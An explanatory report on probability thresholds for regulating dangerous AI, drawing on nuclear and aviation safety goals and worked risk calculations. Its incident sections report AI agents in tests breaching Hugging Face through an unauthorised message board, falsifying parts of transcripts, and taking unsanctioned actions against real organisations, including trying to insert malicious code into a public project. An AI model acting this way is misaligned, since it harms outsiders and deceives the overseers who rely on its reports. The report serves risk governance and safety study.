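# Probability thresholds for mandatory action on dangerous AI capabilities

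## What a probability threshold is and how nuclear power and aviation use one

A probability threshold is a limit on how likely a defined harmful event may be over a stated amount of activity or time, together with an action that someone must take once the estimate crosses the limit. Regulators of nuclear power and civil aviation have used such limits for decades. Researchers now propose them for the most capable general-purpose AI models, whose developers must decide whether to train, release or withdraw systems that could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or that could escape human control. A threshold lets people settle how much danger is too much before a particular decision comes up and money depends on the answer. However, estimates of the danger from AI are far less reliable than estimates of how often a pump fails, which makes a rule that compels action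 based on them less reliable too.

A complete example comes from the nuclear industry. In 1997, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a rule of thumb for plants with an estimated core damage frequency above 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Operators of these plants should propose only changes to the plant's licensing basis that lower the frequency or leave it unchanged, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from 2025. The occurrence that the threshold counts is core damage, meaning a loss of cooling bad enough to wreck the reactor's fuel. This definition also sets the severity, since core damage ruins a plant and can lead to a release of radiation, though it need not kill anyone. The exposure is one reactor running for one year, the number is 1 in 10,000, and the action is the restriction on what the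 operator may propose.

Proposals for AI often include only some of these five parts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals use it to cause a given amount of economic damage. The example includes an occurrence, a severity and a number, which is a limit on marginal risk (the increase over what criminals could do without the system). It doesn't specify a period, such as a week or a decade, or what the developer must do if the system exceeds the limit. An illustration doesn't need these details, but a regulator could not enforce the limit without them.

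### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Three kinds of threshold turn up in AI governance, and they differ in what they measure.

A risk threshold limits the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. One form is a probability threshold, which limits the likelihood of harm of a stated size. Koessler and her co-authors report that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. In many industries that use two such limits, operators must keep any risk between them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

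A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which specified safeguards become mandatory, whatever the estimated probability of harm. For example, a developer might decide to require stronger security and filters before releasing any model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model gets extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained on more than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, and their providers must evaluate the models, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set its threshold at 10^26 operations and mainly imposed reporting duties.

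Developers do not always use these terms this way. OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for limits based on what a model can do, which this report calls capability thresholds.

Training compute is easy to measure and developers can forecast it before training starts, but it is the most distant proxy for harm. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, points out that better algorithms let smaller training runs produce dangerous models, and that a compute threshold also captures large models that can do nothing harmful. Compute is therefore best used as a first filter. Capabilities are a closer proxy, and developers can test for them, which is why Koessler and colleagues treat capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards. But the harm that follows from a given capability also depends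 on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared, so a capability threshold that ignores these factors can as easily be too strict as too lax.

Only a risk threshold deals with harm directly, and that brings an advantage that is easy to overlook: the same unit works across different dangers. A company can compare expected deaths from cyberattacks with expected deaths from biological weapons and spend its safety budget accordingly. If it sets one capability threshold for persuasion and another for autonomy, the two may tolerate very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. (Estimating the risks would already allow the comparison, as Koessler and her co-authors concede; the threshold adds an obligation to act on it.)

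However, Koessler and her co-authors argued in 2024 that, until risk estimates improve, a risk threshold should inform a decision without determining it. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then make decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates do not seem to have improved enough since then. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report from a workshop of 22 experts that the field still has no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is.

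### Frequency and probability

The nuclear figure above is a frequency, which people often read as a probability. A frequency is an expected count per unit of exposure, such as 0.0001 core damage events per reactor-year. It can exceed 1: a machine may break down three times a year. A probability is the chance of at least one occurrence during a particular stretch of exposure, and it cannot exceed 1. If occurrences arrive independently and at a constant rate, the two are related by

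P = 1 − exp(−rate × exposure).

To derive this, we can divide the exposure into *n* equal slices, each with a chance of (rate × exposure)/*n* of containing an occurrence. The chance that no slice contains one is (1 − rate × exposure/*n*)^*n*, which approaches exp(−rate × exposure) as *n* grows. The chance of at least one occurrence is therefore 1 − exp(−rate × exposure).

A reactor with a core damage frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000 per year has about a 0.4% probability of core damage over 40 years. Multiplying the annual rate by the number of years is accurate enough here because the result is small. A hundred such reactors accumulate 4,000 reactor-years over the same period, so the expected number of core damage events is 0.4 and the probability of at least one is 33%. A threshold that limits only the rate doesn't limit this total probability, which also depends on the amount of activity.

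The formula assumes a known, constant rate, and using an average in place of an uncertain rate can overstate the chance of an incident. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a certain route to harm does not work at all and that it produces two incidents a year. The average rate is one a year, which the formula converts to a 63% chance of an incident in the first year. The correct answer is 43%, half of the 86% chance that applies if the route works. The expected number of incidents is the same in both calculations, but in the second they all occur in the case where the route works. Experts on AI often disagree in this way about whether some path to catastrophe is open at all, and averaging their rates hides the disagreement.

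### Fault trees and event trees

Until the mid-1970s, American regulators had no method for calculating core damage frequency. They bounded possible accidents with deliberately pessimistic assumptions and relied on defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that the failure of one would not by itself cause an accident. Nobody quantified the remaining risk. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority had suggested that the acceptable frequency of an accident should depend on how much radioactive iodine it releases, but this criterion was of little use to regulators who could not calculate accident frequencies.

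The calculation came from the NRC's Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) of October 1975. Jackson and her co-authors describe the study as the first large-scale use of fault tree analysis and event tree analysis to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

In a fault tree, the analyst starts with an unwanted result and works backwards to the combinations of component failures, human errors and outside events that could cause it, joining them with AND and OR gates. An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as a loss of power, and branches at each point where a safety system or an operator may succeed or fail. Analysts can combine the two by using a fault tree to calculate the probability at a branch of an event tree.

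In an example with invented numbers, a plant loses its outside power supply once every ten years, a frequency of 0.1 per reactor-year. Emergency cooling then fails if both diesel generators fail to start or if an operator has left a valve in the wrong position. Each generator fails 3% of the time, so both fail with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 if their failures are independent. The valve error has a probability of 0.0001. For rare events, the probability of an OR gate is close to the sum of the separate probabilities, so emergency cooling fails with a probability of about 0.001. Multiplying by the initiating frequency gives a core damage frequency of 0.0001 per reactor-year, or once in 10,000 reactor-years. If the containment building fails one time in ten at the next branch, radioactivity is released once in 100,000 reactor-years.

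Analysts can estimate that last figure without watching a reactor for 100,000 years, because each ingredient is common enough to measure or at least to argue about. But the result depends on the failures being independent. If one flood can disable both generators, so that they fail together 1% of the time, core damage becomes about ten times more frequent, even though each generator is as reliable as before in normal service. The tree also contains only the branches that analysts thought to include. Jackson and colleagues consider this the main reason the method transfers poorly to AI, since listing in advance the ways a system can fail is much harder for a language model in an open-ended environment than for a cooling circuit.

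### The nuclear safety goals and their stand-ins

With a method in hand, the NRC still had to decide what answer to accept. Some limits had already been proposed. In 1973 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, where "serious" meant exposing people to more radiation than the siting rules allowed. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the regulator's standing panel of experts, proposed the same frequency for a quite different amount of harm, comparable to the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

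After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, both the President's commission on the accident and the NRC's own inquiry group urged the agency to state its objectives explicitly. The NRC issued its final policy statement in August 1986, following a trial proposal from its advisory committee, two workshops, a round of public comment and a two-year evaluation. The statement sets two qualitative goals and two numerical health objectives that support them. The goals are that nuclear power should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals, and that its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, without adding significantly to other risks. Under the first numerical objective, an average person within a mile of the plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the risk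 of prompt death from all other accidents. Under the second, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant for the population within ten miles should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these percentages into 5 in 10 million per plant-year for early death and 2 in a million for cancer. Since each objective is a thousandth of the baseline risk, the baselines must be about 5 in 10,000 a year for other fatal accidents and 2 in 1,000 for cancer.

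Regulating by deaths is difficult, however, because to estimate them an analyst has to calculate not only what happens in the reactor and containment but also how much radiation escapes and where people are when it arrives. Each added step adds uncertainty. In 1996 the advisory committee called it impractical to rely exclusively on the health objectives for routine decisions about individual plants. The NRC therefore works with events earlier in an accident, on the reasoning that a plant that keeps those rare enough will also meet the health objectives. The main one is core damage, at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The Commission left a core-melt objective with the same figure out of its 1986 statement but accepted the figure as a benchmark in 1990. *Implementation of the Safety Goals* (Chilk, 1990), a memorandum to the agency's staff, conveyed the Commission's view that it "appears to be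 a very useful subsidiary benchmark".

The other stand-in is a large release of radioactivity. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of safety-critical industries by Behrens and Özcan, says that the NRC requires operators to show that the risk of a large release is below 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year. The NRC's own documents contradict this. Its 1986 policy statement proposed one in a million only as a guideline "for further staff examination" and did not define a large release. The staff spent years looking for a definition, and one they tried was a release with the potential to kill someone off-site. In 1990 the Commission still believed that the guideline was at most ten times stricter than the health objectives. By 1993 the staff had worked out that, at one in a million, any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than those objectives, and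 in June of that year the Commission let them stop looking for one.

For operating American reactors, large *early* release frequency replaced large release frequency, with a guideline of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The staff defined the event as a significant unmitigated release from containment before effective evacuation of the people close by, such that prompt health effects are possible. They chose the figure in 1997, from existing risk assessments, as the value needed to meet the objective for prompt deaths without undue conservatism. It is compatible with that objective, 5 in 10 million, if an average person within a mile has at most a 1 in 20 chance of dying promptly once such a release occurs. New reactor designs may still use large release frequency until the first fuel is loaded, and the text of the policy statement, including the figure of one in a million, has not changed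 since 1986.

The two stand-ins also set separate requirements for preventing an accident and containing it. If core damage happens at most once in 10,000 reactor-years and the containment then fails at most one time in ten, large releases happen at most once in 100,000 reactor-years. The advisory committee split the problem this way in 1980 because it doubted that anyone could demonstrate with much confidence a fuel-melt frequency far below 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. It therefore wanted a second barrier with its own limit instead of a stricter limit on fuel melting.

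In its 1983 version of the policy, the NRC dropped sabotage from the goals and also left out the diversion of nuclear material. It saw no basis for measuring these risks and said it would do everything necessary to keep them very low by other means. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the nuclear model to AI, because many of the AI harms that people most want to limit, such as attacks with biological weapons or on critical infrastructure, are also deliberate.

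The NRC's figures are goals and benchmarks, not legal requirements. The 1986 statement cautions that the goals do not replace regulations and are not a sole basis for licensing decisions. Chilk's memorandum went further and said that, because the results of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) were still so uncertain, "quantitative PRA objectives should not be used as licensing standards or requirements". A decade later, the agency's executive director told the Commission in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) that the policy statement was not a regulation but had influenced various regulatory actions. The law requires plants to provide "adequate protection" of the public, which the NRC judges case by case and presumes wherever a plant complies with NRC regulations.

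Probability thresholds still influence NRC decisions. To require an improvement beyond adequate protection, the NRC must show that it would substantially increase safety and that its cost is justified. The agency's guidelines treat a reduction in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as clearly substantial. Operators generally do the calculations. When the NRC asked every licensee to look for weaknesses in 1988, it did not require full probabilistic assessments, but most licensees had produced one by 1995, though the quality varied. NRC staff review the results, and the advisory committee comments on the policy.

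The NRC kept its numbers advisory even though it had well-understood machines, decades of component data and a mature method. This doesn't seem to show that a number can't determine when action is mandatory. The NRC could keep its numbers advisory because it already had extensive binding engineering rules, and it used the numbers to check whether those rules were good enough. AI regulators have no comparable rules, so a purely advisory threshold would be backed by much less binding regulation.

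### One in a billion per flight-hour

In the United States, a failure that would prevent a large aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely is called a "catastrophic failure condition". Each such condition, taken separately, should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

The derivation starts from the historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight-hours from all causes to do with the aircraft and its operation. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, rather than from causes such as weather or crew error, so the systems in a new design may contribute at most one per 10 million hours if it is to do no worse than older designs. The International Federation of Airworthiness then assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 separate system failure conditions that could bring it down, and divides the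 allowance equally among them, which gives each a limit of one in a billion flight-hours (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹ ÷ 10² = 10⁻⁹).

Every input is a round number, and the hundred failure conditions are assumed by convention rather than counted. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended accident rate even though each one complied. The starting point is the historical accident rate, which regulators took as a baseline to match, rather than a finding about what risk passengers would accept.

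In words, the standard requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". Sassofia (2024), a training firm summarising the European guidance, explains that this means nobody expects the condition to occur during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 50,000 hours accumulates 50 million hours, so by the earlier formula, a single condition with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour has about a 5% chance of occurring in that time. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the expected number of such failures would be five. The standard therefore works as intended only if most conditions are well below the limit.

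Aviation's one-in-a-billion threshold comes from guidance on how to comply with a binding federal regulation, section 25.1309 of the airworthiness standards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised the regulation in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule in force since 26 September 2024. The accompanying advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes acceptable means of showing compliance, and states that they are not the only means and that the document does not have the force of law. Its 1988 predecessor, *AC 25 1309 1A*, describes the numerical ranges as commonly accepted aids that support experienced engineering judgment and supplement tests. The threshold is probably more binding than its status as guidance suggests, because a manufacturer who prefers another method has to persuade the FAA that it is as good.

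Manufacturers do the calculation as part of the system safety assessment they carry out when applying for a type certificate, the approval of a new aircraft design. FAA engineers, or private-sector designees acting for the agency, check the assessment. This arrangement drew heavy criticism after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Manufacturers that also want to sell in Europe have to satisfy the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The FAA matched its 2024 rule to that agency's standards as far as it found possible.

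The FAA combines its probability threshold with a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable an analyst believes that failure to be. The agency also does not ask for a probability where it sees no credible way to produce one. For emergency exits and cabin lighting, for example, it prescribes particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead, because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that it considers the probabilities impossible to determine. An AI regulator could likewise set probability thresholds for harms whose causal paths analysts can trace and prescribe safeguards for the rest.

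### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 AI developers made a related promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds at which the severe risks of a model or system, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". In a parallel ministerial statement, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to identify thresholds of severe risk.

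The Seoul commitments let companies define a threshold by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the context of deployment or other relevant factors. In nuclear power and aviation, a public authority picked the measure and the level, and industry had to show that it met them, whereas under the Seoul commitments the developer does all of this. Most companies chose capabilities, which they could measure. By February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum had reported that capability thresholds were the most common type in company safety frameworks and that risk thresholds were still too hard to estimate. A typical capability threshold is whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Jackson and her co-authors object that this phrase identifies the right danger but is not precise enough to enforce consistently. A company can honour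 the commitments in full without stating how likely a catastrophe may be, or over what period.

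## Defining the occurrence that is counted

A company that wants to set a limit on the probability of a catastrophe first has to define what counts as one. The definition involves several choices, each of which affects how well people can measure the event and what limit makes sense. For example, a limit of one occurrence a year would be far too strict for AI-assisted fraud and far too lax for engineered pandemics.

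### Final harm or precursor event

Events that cause deaths and financial losses are the natural ones to count, because people ultimately want to limit those harms, but nobody can measure the rate of catastrophes by counting them. Suppose a regulator allows one AI-enabled attack with mass casualties per 1,000 years. By the earlier formula, the chance of five years without an attack is 99.5% if the true rate is exactly at the limit, and still 95% if the rate is ten times higher. Five years without an attack are therefore almost no evidence that the rate is below the limit.

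The alternative is to count a precursor, an event that falls short of the harm but completes part of the path to it. Core damage is a precursor of deaths from radiation. For AI, the precursor might be a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon, a thief copying a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or an AI agent attacking a real computer system without permission. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to gather data on near misses and small-scale harm because data on large incidents is so scarce.

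To get from precursors back to harm, an analyst needs more than a count of precursors:

rate of harm = (rate of precursors × probability that a precursor leads to harm) + rate of harm by routes that skip the precursor.

As an invented example, suppose agents try to slip malicious code into widely used software 20 times a year, and one attempt in 1,000 ends in a catastrophe. That makes one catastrophe every 50 years. If catastrophes that involve no such attempt happen once every 30 years, the true rate is more than double the rate calculated from these precursors alone.

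The probability that a precursor leads to catastrophe is hard to estimate. Nuclear engineers can study how often a containment building would fail after core damage, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI, and the figure is likely to change as models improve. A more capable agent might make the same number of attempts but succeed more often, so the limit on precursors would have to become stricter to keep harm at the same tolerated rate. For example, if a regulator tolerates one catastrophe per 1,000 years and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, it can allow one attempt a year. If one in 100 succeeds, it can allow only one every ten years.

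A precursor close to the harm, such as a finished weapon, leaves less to infer but is rarer and so harder to count.

### Severity and scope

A threshold on final harm needs a severity cut-off. Some state laws use more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The computer scientist Stephen Casper and his co-authors adopt similar figures for a "major AI-enabled terror event" because frontier AI laws already use them, he explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* An earlier draft of California's law put the human toll at more than 100 people, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This suggests that legislators chose the figure by judgment.

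A higher cut-off leaves fewer events to count, so the limit on their frequency should be lower. It also excludes smaller events, even when their combined harm is large. If a model helps criminals steal $2 million from each of 1,000 firms, the losses total $2 billion, but if each theft is counted as a separate incident, each falls far below the cut-off. Above the cut-off, an event that kills 60 people counts the same as one that kills 6 million. Regulators in other industries partly address this by setting separate thresholds for the death of an individual and for events that kill many people at once. An AI regulator could use several cut-offs, with a lower permitted frequency for each step up in severity.

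Events near a cut-off are also hard to classify reliably. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop noted that damage estimates differ widely between sources, so the same attack may be above a billion dollars in one database and below it in another.

The number must also fit how many kinds of event the definition covers. Koessler and her co-authors recount that the US space launch industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. It later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same total. An AI company that sets one limit for biological attacks and another for cyberattacks has to check what they add up to. Defining the occurrence by its outcome is also safer than defining it by its route, as in "an attack using a pathogen that the model helped design", because any list of routes will probably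 have gaps. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Location matters less for an AI model than for a reactor. The nuclear health objectives cover only people near the plant, but a model available worldwide can contribute to harm anywhere.

### How much the AI must have contributed

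Suppose a terrorist who has spent months talking to a chatbot carries out an attack. Whether the attack counts as an occurrence depends on the causal test. Koessler and her co-authors suggest, as a minimum, the "but-for" test from law, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the model. This test is too broad on its own, since a model that only helped the attacker catch the right train might meet it. They therefore suggest that a threshold could cover only first-order effects, the harms that result directly from developing, deploying or using the system. This would include harm by malicious users but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. They concede that the distinction can be unclear.

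The but-for test can also count too few attacks. If three companies offer models that would have served the attacker equally well, the attack would have happened without any one of them, so none of the three passes the test. This is probably the more serious defect for a threshold that applies to a single developer, because substitutes are common. Casper estimates that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about six months.

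California's definition of catastrophic risk instead covers harm to which a model will "materially contribute", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws. This test handles substitutes better, because the model an attacker used may have contributed materially even if another would have worked as well. But the law's definitions don't set a minimum size for a material contribution, so two honest investigators could easily disagree about whether a model's contribution counts.

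Whichever test a regulator picks, the evidence for applying it is often missing. Casper says that, in an attack in India, people had consulted AI models about making poisons such as ricin, but that doesn't show that the advice made any difference. Records of cyberattacks are worse. Jackson and her co-authors report that the common portals for tracking software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's contribution, even where other sources confirm it. They also report that historical records often show that an incident occurred but not which tools the attackers used.

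Analysts can give each attack a probability that the AI was decisive, rather than a yes or no, and add these up, so that 20 attacks at 30% each count as six occurrences. This makes the uncertainty in each judgment explicit but doesn't make the judgments more accurate. Causation is much easier to establish when an AI agent does the damage itself without being asked, which is one reason to count misuse and loss of control separately.

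### Total risk, marginal risk and the baseline

Criminals attacked computer networks long before language models existed, so a threshold on the total number of attacks would hold AI developers responsible even for attacks that would have happened without AI. For dangers that AI makes worse, Koessler and her co-authors therefore usually prefer to limit marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds. For a danger that only AI can create, such as a system escaping human control, the baseline is zero, so marginal risk equals total risk.

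They add that the increase should be in absolute terms, and give the example of heart attacks and sharks. In a country where heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year and sharks kill two, a 5% rise means 5,000 extra deaths from heart attacks and one extra death from sharks every ten years. The same goes for AI. A 5% rise in a type of cyberattack that happens 200 times a year adds ten attacks, while a 5% rise in a biological attack expected once in 1,000 years adds one every 20,000 years. A company that limited both increases to 5% would be applying wildly different standards. For rare harms the mistake can also run the other way, because a tripling sounds alarming even when the absolute increase is tiny. (Whether it is tolerable then depends on how many people such an attack would kill.)

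Marginal risk is harder to measure than total risk because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. If attacks occur at random and average 40 a year, the annual count typically varies by about six by chance alone. If a model caused five extra attacks, the increase could not be distinguished from chance in one year's figures.

The size of the increase also depends on the baseline. Suppose the annual probability of some attack would be 1% in a world without AI, existing models have raised it to 1.6%, and a new model would raise it to 1.7%. The increase is 0.7 percentage points relative to a world without AI, but 0.1 relative to the present. A limit of 0.5 percentage points would therefore forbid the release under the first baseline and allow it under the second.

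A serious flaw in measuring each model against the present is that ten successive releases could each add 0.1 points and comply, yet together raise the risk by a whole point. The measured increase also depends on whether "the present" includes the company's own earlier models or only those of its competitors. Koessler and her co-authors also worry that if the baseline includes models that competitors are *expected* to release, each company could justify being reckless on the grounds that the others will be reckless too.

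A fixed baseline avoids this, and California's law contains something close to one. The law excludes risks from information that a model outputs if people can already get that information in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks). A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous instructions by pointing out that a rival's model gives them too.

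The fixed baseline is becoming impossible to observe. Jackson and her co-authors expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become increasingly hard to find, because attackers are building AI into their work in ways that are not obvious. Researchers may then have to recruit participants, give only some of them access to a model and compare the results. That can work for a single step, such as planning an experiment, but nobody can run such a study for a whole attack.

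### Attempts and events inside tests

Counting attempts as well as successes gives an analyst far more data, but the analyst then has to know how attempts relate to harm. Much of the best evidence on what AI agents attempt comes from tests. Two incidents from July 2026 show how much the counting rule matters.

In the larger incident, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of these took part in the attack.

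If the occurrence is a breach of an outside organisation, the count is one. If it is an agent taking part in a breach, the count is about 700, or 58% of the agents on the message board. That percentage is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out the agents that never used the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the share that took part was 3.5% or less. If the occurrence must cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, the count is zero unless the financial damage turns out to reach that amount.

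For a limit on breaches, it seems right to count the attack by the 700 agents as one breach. The agents shared information, and one of them handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, so their decisions to attack were not independent. Treating them as 700 separate pieces of evidence would make an estimate look much more precise than it is. An incident log should still record the number of agents separately, as a measure of the event's size.

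The second incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of these runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

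The 10 runs are 8.2% of the total, while the 19 actions come to 0.16 per run. The first figure is a proportion and the second a frequency, so a limit of "0.1" would be met under one definition and broken under the other. The published counts also allow a breakdown by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions | Share of runs | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 | 20.9% | 0.40 |
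| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2.9% | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8.2% | 0.16 |

The overall rate of 8.2% does not describe any one model. It would probably have been lower if AISI had run Mythos 5 less often, even if every model had behaved the same way. The 19 actions were also not 19 separate incidents, because AISI attributes most of them to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The runs were not fully independent either, since later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

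None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within its scope. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

A rule based on where an action's effects occur would be better than one that excludes everything that happens in a test. An unauthorised action against an outsider counts, even if it began in a test, while one that stays within a simulated network is only evidence of what the agent might do in the real world. Both incidents affected people and organisations that had not agreed to take part, so excluding them would leave out the clearest cases available. This rule would also make it harder to exclude an awkward event by calling it a test.

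### Incident definitions and missing reports

A regulator counting occurrences depends on what others have to report, and official definitions vary a good deal. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, distinguishes an "AI incident", where an AI system has led to harm, from an "AI hazard", where it could plausibly do so. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by actual results, including a single death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definitions of "AI incident" and "serious incident" both cover results caused "directly or indirectly", so they are wider than a definition limited to first-order effects.

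California requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them involve harm that has already happened. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. This leaves out one of the most useful precursors, since a thief may have the weights for months before hurting anyone. The fourth kind, which does not require harm, covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" does not count.

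The Hugging Face breach is a borderline case under this wording. It happened during an evaluation, but the evaluation tested whether agents could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Whether that falsification amounts to a critical safety incident probably depends on the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk", which lawyers could interpret differently.

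New York's RAISE Act originally used a broader definition. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that a "safety incident" included events that merely suggested a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to its weights, a critical failure of controls or a model acting autonomously without a user's request. Legislators have since amended the act, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that it now shares California's definition of catastrophic risk. Developers have 72 hours to disclose an incident in New York and 15 days in California, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

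The reports that developers file in California are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals once a year. Researchers will not be able to use these totals to find out how often one company's models cause problems.

The larger gap comes from incidents that developers never notice or never report. If they detect and report one incident in five, two reports a year mean ten incidents. If better monitoring then raises the share to four in five, the same ten incidents produce eight reports, and a threshold based on reports would wrongly register a fourfold increase in danger. AISI's experience suggests that detection can be patchy even at a careful organisation. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and staff discovered it on 28 July through general security monitoring because they had no system for watching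 the evaluation while it ran. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

Participants in Jackson and her co-authors' workshop pointed out that developers also have reasons to publicise successes more readily than failures. METR wants companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Even a complete list of such cases would not be enough to calculate a rate without knowing how much work the agents did over the same period.

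## Choosing the unit of exposure

METR's 44 cases would be alarming if the agents had worked for 10,000 hours in total, and much less so if they had worked for 10 billion. The unit a regulator uses to measure this activity determines who can check the rate, because different organisations hold the data for each unit. It also determines whether capping the rate would cap total harm.

### The candidate units

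| Unit | What it measures | Who holds the data | Risks it fits | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | One request to a model and its answer | The company hosting the model | Bad answers, such as wrong medical advice | Serious misuse takes many queries, and most queries carry no risk |
| Action | One step by an agent, such as running a command | The developer, or the customer whose tools the agent uses | Accidents such as deleting a database | Reading a file and deleting one count equally |
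| Agent-hour | One agent working for an hour | Whoever runs the agents | Accidents and unauthorised behaviour in long tasks | Faster agents do more in an hour |
| Test or training run | One evaluation, or one training process | The developer or an outside tester | Loss of control before release | Runs differ enormously in size |
| User-week | One person using a service in a given week | The developer, from account records | Harm to users themselves | A few attackers disappear among millions of ordinary users |
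| Model release | One decision to make a model available | The developer, though nobody can count later use of a downloadable model | Misuse after an irreversible release | The unit fixes neither the period nor the amount of use |
| Developer-year | Everything one company does in a year | The developer | Theft of model weights | More developers mean more total risk |
| World-year | Everything all developers and users do in a year | No single body | Catastrophes that can hit anyone | No company can tell from its own data whether the limit holds |

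Queries are the easiest unit to test. Most safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts, produce a failure rate per prompt. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on such proportions. Estimating total harm from these proportions also requires knowing how often people make each type of request. In one of the survey's examples, the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to refuse about half of the test prompts on sexual content and about half of those on violence and extremism. After weighting by how common such requests are in real use, the estimated frequency of failures was 3.0% for sexual content and 0.4% for violence and extremism.

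For agents, the choice between actions and hours matters because agents work at different speeds. An agent that takes 200 actions an hour and does something unauthorised once in 100,000 actions does so once every 500 hours. If its successor is equally reliable per action but takes 1,000 actions an hour, it does so once every 100 hours. A limit per agent-hour would reflect this fivefold increase in the incidents an operator has to deal with each day, but a limit per action would not.

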